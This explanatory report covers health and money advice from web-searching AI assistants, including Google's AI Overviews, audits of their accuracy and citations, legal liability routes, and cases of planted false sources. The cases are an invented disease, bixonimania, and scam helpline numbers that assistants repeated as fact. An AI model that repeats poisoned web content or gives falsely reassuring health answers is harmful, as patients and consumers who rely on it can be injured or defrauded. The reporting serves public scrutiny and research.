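# Health and money advice from AI assistants that search the web: failures, evidence and consumer protection law

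## How web-searching assistants answer health and money questions, and which laws can apply

A search-grounded assistant is an AI system that answers a question by retrieving web pages and writing its answer from them. One example is Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its ordinary search results. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude can work the same way. They are general-purpose assistants, which means their makers do not build or sell them for one regulated service, such as medicine or investment advice, though people ask them about both.

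These assistants can also answer without searching. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and the model can reply from that training alone. The same question about a medicine may therefore get an answer with sources that anyone can open or an answer with none, and the user may not notice the difference. The British consumer organisation Which? tells people to look for a web-search option because many tools leave it off by default. An AI Overview, by contrast, always comes from a search.

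Doctors and financial advisers answer health and money questions under licence, and a patient or client harmed by a bad answer usually knows whom to pursue. Responsibility is harder to assign when the answer comes from an assistant that searches the web, because a publisher wrote the page, a search engine ranked it and a model generated the final text.

### How many people ask

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% to learn about treatments. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.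 In a December 2025 survey by the venture fund Rock Health, summarised in EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 55% of people who used AI for health questions checked prescription drugs and side effects.

Most Americans who ask AI about health use the answers to supplement ordinary care. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users, which it projects to about 14 million adults, had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. In an older British survey, conducted by Which? in September 2025, 19% always or often relied on AI for medical advice.

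OpenAI publishes worldwide counts of how many people ask ChatGPT about health. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health and that over 40 million people asked about it every day. About 200 million people, a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, asked each week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a weekly figure of 230 million in June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave 300 million in July. A 30% rise in five weeks looks too steep to be growth alone, and the June figure may have been out of date. The counts may also overstate the number of people, since someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a problem that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* discusses.

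The worldwide figure for money is lower than the one for health and covers a longer period. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The best national data come from the UK, where the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with a bank account in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* found that 16% of those who managed any of their own finances used AI for at least one such task. Among people who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI. Use was highest for pensions and investments (about a third) and in the small group seeking debt advice (nearly half), where a human adviser costs most or where people may find it hardest to talk to one. Depending on the product,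 between 62% and 80% of users compared the AI's advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion.

These figures don't separate answers that came from a search from answers that came from training, except for AI Overviews, which always involve a search. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews and about half use chatbots. ChatGPT is also moving toward search. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of OpenAI's consumer product, puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20% of Google's volume. OpenAI counts health and finance questions among these queries.

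### One question about two medicines

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "Can my dad take ibuprofen with lisinopril? He's 74 and his back is bad." Ibuprofen is an over-the-counter painkiller, and lisinopril is a common tablet for high blood pressure. The right answer depends on his health and his other medicines. Many people take both for a few days without trouble, but ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and together they can injure the kidneys. The risk to the kidneys is highest in people who are old or dehydrated, have kidney disease, or also take a diuretic (a "water tablet").

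The assistant rarely searches for her sentence as she wrote it. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's version, which it calls query fan-out, generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing them. The ibuprofen question might turn into "ibuprofen lisinopril interaction", "painkillers with blood pressure medicine" and "back pain relief", none of which mentions the father's age. Nothing in those queries would direct the search to pages about older patients.

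Rewriting a question as search queries can also preserve a mistake in it. If she had asked how much ibuprofen he should take "to help the lisinopril work", the assistant might well have searched for a dose. Testers use false-premise questions, which contain a factual error, to see whether an assistant corrects the error or answers without correcting it.

The next step is the search. To appear as a supporting link in an AI Overview, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract; Google's *AI features and your website* lists no further technical requirement. Nobody checks medical claims at this stage, so a hospital leaflet, a supplement shop's blog and a forum thread are all eligible. The ranking system often puts them in a sensible order, but sometimes a poor page gets through. When Which? asked about the best time to book flights, an AI Overview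 drew on a three-year-old Reddit thread. ChatGPT also pointed to Reddit when asked whether vaping is worse than smoking, although Which? did not record whether ChatGPT's search tool was on.

Pages are long, so a typical system cuts them into passages, scores each passage against the queries and gives the model only the few that score highest. Retrieval is this whole process, from the search to the choice of passages. It can leave out an important warning even when the page is accurate. A sentence such as "most people on blood pressure tablets can take ibuprofen for a few days" closely matches the woman's question and will score well, but the warning about diuretics may be four paragraphs lower, under a heading about kidneys, and never reach the model.

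The model then writes an answer from the question, the passages and what it learned in training. It can apply a statement about paracetamol to ibuprofen, or combine two pages that deal with different doses. It can also omit a condition such as "for a few days". This is a smaller error but probably a more common one, because a summary has to leave something out and conditions add length. The model can also disregard a good source. On a travel question, Copilot listed Which? among its sources but relied on other research and gave advice that differed from Which?'s own.

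Finally, the system attaches citations. Some systems produce the links along with the text, and others match finished sentences to pages. Either way, a link beside a sentence shows only that the system associated the two. The page may cover the right drugs but contain nothing about the claim. OpenAI warns its users of this and advises them to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

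None of these steps involves asking about the patient. A pharmacist who heard the same question would ask about the father's kidneys, his other tablets, and how much ibuprofen he meant to take and for how long. An AI Overview appears as a finished summary in reply to a single search, with no questions beforehand. A chatbot can ask questions first, and OpenAI has been training its models to do so more often. The company told reporters in January that its GPT-5 models were more likely to ask follow-up questions, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and in June it claimed further gains for a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Since July, American users have also been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which could supply the missing facts without a question. But OpenAI points out that the records may still list a medicine the patient has stopped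 taking.

### Source errors, writing errors and omissions

These failures differ in where the fault lies, which also matters in law. In a source error, the assistant accurately repeats a page that is wrong, such as a blog stating that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure medicine. In a writing error, the assistant misstates a page that is correct. In an omission, every sentence may be true, but the answer misleads because it leaves out a condition that matters to the particular reader. Better ranking of search results helps with source errors but does little for the other two. An omission can arise at almost any stage, including when the assistant rewrites the query, selects passages, shortens a sentence or fails to ask the user a relevant question.

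Evaluators usually measure part of this by citation support, which is whether the page cited for a statement contains what the statement claims. They split an answer into separate factual statements, open the page cited for each one and compare the two. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, eight have links, and six of the eight linked pages support their statements. Support is then 75% of linked statements but 60% of all statements, so a reader who sees a single percentage needs to know which one it is.

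An answer can score high and still be wrong or incomplete. A source error passes the test because the false page does contain the false claim, and an omission passes because there is no sentence to check. A true statement can also fail if it lacks a proper link. The test detects writing errors and little else, so a serious test of health or money answers also needs an expert who knows what a correct and complete answer would include.

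The risk from source errors alone can grow with the number of pages an assistant uses. If it draws on five pages, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong on the point, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

The 23% figure is the chance that at least one page the model reads is wrong. The answer's error rate depends on how the model uses the pages. If it relied on one page picked at random, it would repeat an error 5% of the time. If it always followed the majority, at least three pages would have to be wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The error rate would be 23% only if a single wrong page were always enough to make the answer wrong.

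The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because health and finance sites copy from one another. If all five pages derive from one text, the chance that any of them is wrong drops back to 5%, but an error in that text appears in all five, so siding with the majority gives no protection. The 5% rate can also vary by question, since someone who plants a false page will aim it at a particular one. The calculation also excludes errors and omissions the model makes when writing its answer. It can still leave out the diuretic when all five pages are correct.

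### Five legal routes

No single statute in the UK, the US or the EU makes a company legally responsible for an assistant's wrong answer. Regulators and injured people instead rely on older law, most of which lawmakers and judges developed with shops, doctors, manufacturers and publishers in mind.

A deceptive practice is a claim or omission by a business that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can bring a case under federal law, and state attorneys general can do so under state statutes, most of which also let consumers sue. These authorities do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or, in general, find an injured customer. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a business has broken the equivalent rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover,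 while individual consumers have narrower rights, tied to a contract or a payment. National authorities and consumer associations enforce similar law across the EU. These laws fit a company's statements about its assistant, such as a claim that it is accurate or safe for health questions, better than they fit one bad answer about ibuprofen. It is open to argument whether an answer is itself a commercial claim when the company is not selling anything in it.

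A person who suffered harm, or the family after a death, can sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm another person), that it fell short of that duty, and that the failure caused the damage. Causation is hard to prove if the person also read other pages or ignored a warning. Duty may be even harder to establish. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia when eating wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI company can argue that it has no such duty either, and for a source error the comparison has some force. It is weaker for a writing error, because the company's own system composes the answer, whereas the publisher in *Winter* had not written the book.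 The same distinction can be drawn under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of information that somebody else provided. People who lose money face an extra obstacle. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), English courts have generally allowed claims for purely financial loss from a careless statement only where the speaker took on responsibility towards the claimant and the claimant reasonably relied on the statement. A disclaimer that tells users to consult a professional is partly an attempt to prevent those conditions from being met.

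Product liability is a maker's responsibility for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a bad investment, so product liability is much more useful for claims about medicines than about money. American claimants usually argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. It has long been unclear whether information counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice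 did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 expressly treat software as a product, but whether information counts as one remains open to argument.

Licensing law reserves certain advice for people a regulator has approved. To enforce it, regulators and prosecutors must show that the assistant's output falls within the reserved activity; the quality of the advice hardly matters. In the UK, a firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation to recommend a particular investment to a customer, which is regulated advice, but not to give general information about how funds work. The line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, warns that general-purpose tools could influence financial decisions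 without clear oversight. The perimeter also governs whether consumers have a formal route to complain and obtain compensation, and only 40% of consumers in the FCA's survey knew that they would have none after following a general-purpose assistant's advice. In health, American states license the practice of medicine itself, and Axios reports that some have passed new laws banning chatbots from making therapeutic decisions. British law mainly restricts who may call themselves a doctor, and lets anyone provide health information.

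Advertising rules apply only when somebody promotes a product or service. Any member of the public can complain to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot award compensation. An advertisement must be recognisable as one and must not mislead, and the advertiser must hold evidence for factual claims. Stricter rules also apply to health and money. The UK and the EU both ban advertising prescription medicines to the general public. In the UK, an authorised firm must generally issue or approve a financial promotion, which is an invitation or inducement in the course of business to engage in investment or certain other financial activity. The FCA enforces this requirement. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission polices misleading advertisements and competitors can sue over them, while the Food and Drug Administration oversees advertisements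 for prescription drugs. Which? found that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, offered links to tax-refund companies that charge high fees alongside the free government service. If the companies paid for those links, several of these advertising rules could apply. If the assistants simply found the links on the web, a complaint would have to rely on other laws.

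## Google's AI Overviews and the January 2026 health investigation

On 2 January 2026, the British newspaper the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people misleading and sometimes dangerous health advice. Its reporters had collected summaries from the top of Google's results and asked medical charities and health specialists to judge them. These failures came from an assistant meant to base its answers on search results, although a later audit raises doubts about how much the model relies on the pages it retrieves.

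### What the specialists objected to

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer not to eat high-fat foods. Specialists said the standard advice is the opposite and warned that patients who followed the overview could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, and a tumour can cut off the supply, so patients lose weight easily. Doctors commonly prescribe replacement enzymes and encourage a high-calorie diet, because a patient who has lost a lot of weight may be too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* describes the advice as correct but lacking crucial context. That seems too generous, because the overview gave the advice to anyone with the disease, while a dietitian might give it only to a particular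 patient.

Another overview listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). The test looks for abnormal cells from the cervix. A woman with unusual bleeding and a recent clear result could wrongly conclude she didn't need to see a doctor. The Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries from different sources. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

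The question in the liver example was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, reported that the overview gave ranges without accounting for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. According to The Independent, experts feared that seriously ill people would think their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments.

### Why a normal liver result can mislead

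Some liver blood tests measure substances, such as the enzyme ALT, whose levels rise when damaged liver cells leak their contents into the blood. Others, such as the test for the protein albumin, reflect how well the liver is working. A laboratory typically sets a test's normal range by testing a group of apparently healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results, so about one healthy person in 20 falls outside the range on any given test. The method doesn't guarantee that a sick person's result will fall outside the range.

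The limits also differ between laboratories and groups of people. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guidelines put the upper limit of a healthy ALT level at 29 to 33 units per litre for men and 19 to 25 for women, while many laboratories use a limit of around 40 or higher. A woman whose result is 38 could therefore be within the normal range on a generic list and still need further tests.

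ALT is also a better measure of current injury to liver cells than of scarring that has built up over years. Someone with cirrhosis (severe scarring) can have a normal ALT level, partly because fewer working cells remain to leak the enzyme. Doctors therefore read ALT alongside other blood tests, scans, earlier results and the patient's history.

In an invented example, doctors test 1,000 people at high risk, of whom 100 have advanced liver scarring. ALT levels are normal in 40 of those 100 people and in 800 of the other 900. Of the 840 people with normal results, 40 therefore have advanced scarring, or nearly 5%. A normal result roughly halves the risk from 10% but does not rule out the disease. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* notes that liver disease can also progress without obvious symptoms, so a person who skips the follow-up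 may have no other warning for years.

### Google's reply

Google said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of its overviews were factual. It also said that they linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The screenshot complaint may be fair in some cases, since cropping can cut off a warning, but outsiders can't easily check because the same search may later produce a different summary.

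The links are a weaker defence, because an overview could copy a hospital's liver test ranges accurately but drop the page's warning to discuss the results with a doctor. Checking whether the cited page supports the overview's claims would not detect that omission.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, using real search queries and reworded versions of some of them. About 89% of the overviews they saw did not suggest consulting a medical professional. Many questions about babies don't need a doctor, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when a summary should recommend one. Even so, Google could not assume that a misleading summary would include this advice to correct it.

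Google also said that overviews were as accurate as featured snippets, the web page passages it displays prominently in its results. Hu and colleagues compared the two on 322 results pages that showed both, and found that the answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases, most often because they gave different numbers, such as ages or durations. When two answers conflict, at least one is likely to mislead somebody, so matching the accuracy of featured snippets is a weak standard.

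### What selected examples can show

The Guardian's examples show that Google gave these answers to the public and that specialists considered them harmful. They also show how a particular error could hurt someone, which an average score would not show. They cannot show how often overviews are wrong, because reporters looking for failures will find some whether the error rate is 20% or 0.1%. Estimating that rate would require experts to judge every answer in a random sample of health searches, which the newspaper did not do.

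Google's claim about the "vast majority" could be true even if many people see dangerous errors. Google handles about 14 billion searches a day, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children. If 1% of those searches produced a health overview, and 1% of those overviews contained a dangerous error, people would see 1.4 million dangerous summaries a day, while 99% of health overviews would be free of such errors. Both percentages are assumptions, and only Google has the records needed to estimate the real ones. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

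The harm also depends on what people do after reading a summary. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* is an interview study in which participants searched while thinking aloud. Most of those who read the overviews were sceptical, and nobody reported stopping at the overview. But people may be more careful when a researcher is watching. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center data showing that Google users are less likely to click on ordinary results when an AI summary appears.

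### Which sites the overviews cite

Soon after the Guardian's report, SE Ranking, which sells software for improving websites' visibility in search, published a much larger study of sources. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) analysed 50,807 German-language health searches that the company ran from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube was the most-cited site, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%), but ranked 11th in the ordinary results for the same searches.

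Deda writes that overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as netdoktor.de, a large German health portal, but the study's own counts give a ratio of 2.7. Deda also reports that German government institutions received 0.39% of citations. That figure appears to exclude gesundheitsinformation.de, described in the study as the government's official health portal. The site's share of citations to the ten most-cited sites implies that it received about 1.25% of all citations.

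Counting citations by website also can't show whether the medical information was good, because both hospitals and people with no medical training publish videos on YouTube. Of the 25 most-cited videos, 24 came from medical channels, though these 25 accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube links. In a reply reported by NDTV, Google similarly said that overviews are meant to favour good material on any platform. Deda's broader finding, that about 66% of citations went to less reliable sources, depends on how the company classified the sites. It counted online pharmacies as more reliable and most other commercial sites as less reliable.

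Agnoli and colleagues made a more careful comparison in the United States in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 health questions and compared the pages that each overview cited with the top five ordinary results. The overviews cited only 44% of those results. They cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, while the ordinary results included more pages from academic health systems and government services. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page identified a qualified author or disclosed its funding. But the differences were small, and the measures do not test whether the medical content is correct.

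The result may not hold outside health. Agnoli and colleagues note that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 trending searches, found that overviews cited websites that were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. The difference could arise because Google's ordinary rankings apply stricter standards to health than to most subjects, so departing from them is more likely to make an overview's sources less credible.

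### How accurate the summaries are

Agnoli and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on accuracy. They took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's published set of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written criteria for each conversation that award points for things a good answer should include and deduct points for harmful or inaccurate claims. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers used an automated classifier to test whether the citations supported the answers, and had another AI model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers against the physicians' criteria. In a separate check, agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians was slightly higher than agreement among physicians.

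Many of the citations did not support the text. The researchers estimated that 57% of the linked statements they could test had support (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%), after correcting for the errors of a classifier that was stricter than human checkers. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. In addition, 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting those as unsupported lowers the share with support to about 40%, excluding statements that the researchers could not judge because a cited page was unavailable.

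On the physicians' criteria, overviews earned 38% of the available points. They lost points for omissions as well as errors, so this does not mean that 62% of their content was wrong. They scored 54% for accuracy and only 22% for completeness, and even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. The format explains part of this, because the overviews averaged 283 words and HealthBench designed its criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer. An omission can still be serious, as the liver example shows.

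On one general check, 93% of the overviews contained no factually incorrect information. But of the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22% made at least one of those claims. The figure was 28% even among those that had passed the general check. Graders probably find more mistakes when they know which ones to look for. The 22% covers only questions where physicians expected a specific mistake, so it is not an error rate for all health overviews. The overviews that made such claims were about 13% of all 3,474 usable ones, which is the minimum error rate for this set of questions if the grading was right.

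Citation support had no measurable relationship to an overview's accuracy and completeness. The 9% of overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. The model may write mostly from its training, with the system finding matching links afterwards, or the retrieved pages may themselves be out of date or incomplete. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. If the first is right, better sources alone would do little to improve the answers.

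Their questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, and came from a test set rather than a record of Google searches. Repeating the analysis on 1,714 shorter questions did not change the main conclusions.

Other audits report higher citation support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 11% of claims lacked support from the cited sources. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test on general factual questions that the AI start-up Oumi ran at the request of the New York Times. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. Google objected that the questions did not resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi used an AI model as the judge and sells tools for building such models.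 It checked claims only against the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page.

Oumi ran part of its test twice, before and after Google moved overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from 52% to 38%.

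The audits also give some support to Mind's complaint about mental health. Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media tested Google's AI features on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Overviews gave a crisis line or medical referral for 58% of the 214 messages that its researchers judged to clearly need one. The rate was 47% for messages about psychosis and 38% for those about eating disorders. One tester, whose earlier searches had contained signs of an eating disorder, wrote of feeling better after vomiting, and the overview called this completely normal.

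By contrast, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency in 95% of 413 emergency conversations. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. HealthBench's emergency questions mostly describe a medical problem and ask what to do, while many of Common Sense Media's testers wrote short, indirect statements, as a distressed child might.

### Removing summaries one search at a time

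After the Guardian presented its findings, Google removed the overviews for two searches: the question about liver blood tests quoted earlier, and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". The Guardian found that slight variations, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), could still produce an overview. By 12 January, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) had reported that Google acted only on specific phrases, not on health searches as a whole.

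Several hours after the Guardian's follow-up report, the variations tested no longer produced overviews, according to Storyboard18, but Google still invited users to put the same question to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search feature. Google does not comment on individual removals, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of "Dangerous" Medical Information*. Search Engine Journal reported that the company did say it acts under its policies when overviews misinterpret web content or miss context.

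Blocking exact searches is quick, but it can't cover all the ways people phrase a question. Suppose people use five names for liver tests and four terms for a normal range, and add "for men", "for women", "over 60" or nothing. That makes 80 searches, before counting misspellings or the names of individual enzymes. Someone also has to notice each bad answer before the search can be blocked. The Guardian had reporters and specialists to do this for a handful of topics, but a patient who gets a falsely reassuring answer has no reason to report it.

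When Google removes a summary, the searcher sees ordinary results instead, which may well be safer, but the model can still make the same mistake in response to another question. A broader remedy would be to block summaries for whole categories of question, such as how to interpret a test result, or to check each summary before showing it. Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google turn off overviews for questions that are too complex or risky.

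Google already had a way to withhold a summary after generating it. In their 2025 audit, Hu and colleagues found that Google had left 157 overviews in the code of results pages but hidden them from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The researchers don't know how Google chose which to hide, but the pattern suggests that it was screening for poor or contentious content. A similar check could look for test ranges given without a warning that they vary by age, sex and laboratory.

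### What Google changed later in 2026

In March, Google confirmed that it had dropped What People Suggest, a feature that used AI to organise health tips from online discussions. It is unclear whether the investigation prompted the removal. A spokesperson called the removal part of a "broader simplification" of the results page and said it had nothing to do with quality or safety, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes 'What People Suggest,' Expands Health AI Tools* (2026). TechSpot reported that the spokesperson also said Google had removed the feature months earlier and had announced the simplification publicly, but that the post Google pointed to did not mention the feature. Around the same time, Google announced an AI-powered "Ask" button for eligible health videos on YouTube.

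Other changes gave AI answers more room. In May, Google added a box beneath overviews that takes follow-up questions into AI Mode. This could help with health questions, because AI Mode can use what a person has already said. In Common Sense Media's tests, AI Mode supplied crisis help in 77% of the cases that needed it, and overviews did so in 58%. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google began expanding overviews for some searches in August, which pushed the ordinary results further down the page.

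Google did not withdraw overviews from health searches in general, as the 96.4% rate in September shows. An earlier analysis by the search-data company Ahrefs, published in November 2025, found overviews on 44% of medical searches. Coverage did not necessarily double, because longer questions are more likely to produce an overview and the September questions were unusually long.

Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that in October the "AI Overview" label disappeared from some summaries on desktop but remained on phones. It was unclear whether this was a test, a fault or a lasting change. Without the label, readers have less reason to suspect that the summary may differ from the pages it cites.

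## False pages as sources: an invented disease and fake helpline numbers

An assistant can mislead people by accurately repeating false information from a web page. A Swedish researcher showed this in 2024 using an invented disease. Fraudsters also publish fake helpline numbers for airlines, cruise companies and banks.

### A disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Her team published two blog posts and two papers in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew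 It Was Fake*. The first post appeared on 16 March. The papers followed on 26 April and 6 May on a preprint server, a website where researchers post studies before peer review.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), is written as the report of a clinical trial, but its methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals". In the trial, fifty people sit under a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day for four weeks, and the pigmentation around their eyes rises by 15%, against less than 2% in a control group. The paper mentions skin types Q and Z, although the standard Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI, and its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which look green to red. It attributes its funding to "the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic,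 translates roughly as "lying loser".

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A real patient could get the same answer, since people tend to keep asking when their symptoms have no obvious cause.

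It is unknown whether the assistants were searching the web when they gave these answers. Osmanovic Thunström mostly attributes the answers to training, especially on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that AI companies train on. The timing makes search more likely for the earliest answers. They came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. The second paper did not exist yet, and the first had been online for a few days at most, so the blog posts alone may have been enough to produce these answers.

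A later stunt worked even faster. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented article about tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, and Gemini and ChatGPT repeated it as fact within 24 hours, according to the newsletter The Donut (2026). Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not repeat it. Still, outsiders often can't tell whether an answer came from a search because, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, AI companies do not disclose how their systems decide when to run one.

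A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots state more confidently that the disease was real. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after the journal *Nature* had asked about it, and *Nature* published its own account on 7 April. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second fake paper (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024, all invented names) for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after it had been online for 23 months.

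Several assistants then began to describe the disease as a hoax, but that doesn't prove they had become better at detecting hoaxes. After the news coverage, many web pages called bixonimania fake, so an assistant that just repeated what it found would now give the right answer.

The experiment had no control group and did not measure how often assistants made the mistake. Nobody knows how many real patients heard of bixonimania from a chatbot. The newsletter aicentral points out that a widely shared thread in May 2026 presented OpenAI's estimate of ChatGPT's daily health traffic, 40 million, as the number of people ChatGPT had diagnosed with the disease.

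### Fraudsters' numbers in search summaries

Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship in Venice. He could not find a phone number in the cruise line's app, so he searched Google and called one that he said an AI Overview had highlighted. The man who answered knew the pick-up points and prices, and offered to waive the shuttle fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two bogus charges appeared on his card, he told The Washington Post (*Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number*, 2025). He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed, though the article does not make clear whether that included the $768.

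The reporter and a search consultant, Mike Blumenthal, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number as the helpline for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Google replied that its overviews and search results direct people to official numbers for common searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the examples and was working on "rarer queries". OpenAI said that ChatGPT's information can take time to update and that many of the web pages it had referred to seemed to have disappeared, so ChatGPT had evidently been searching the web.

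Android Authority reported that a Reddit user asked Google how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking and got an AI overview with a scam phone number. The scammers tell callers that the correction will cost hundreds of dollars.

In two of the costlier cases, the published accounts do not establish that the fake number came from an AI summary. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon called a number that Google displayed while she was trying to change a Swiss International Air Lines flight for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. She signed a card authorisation, but American Express stopped the resulting charge of $4,500. A 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after he searched Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company (Tech Edition, 2025). Ordinary Google results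 also carried fake helplines, as Ovide (2024) described a year before Rivlin's call. But when Tech Edition tried Google's AI Mode, it listed "customer service contact options" for Swiggy, which has no customer helpline.

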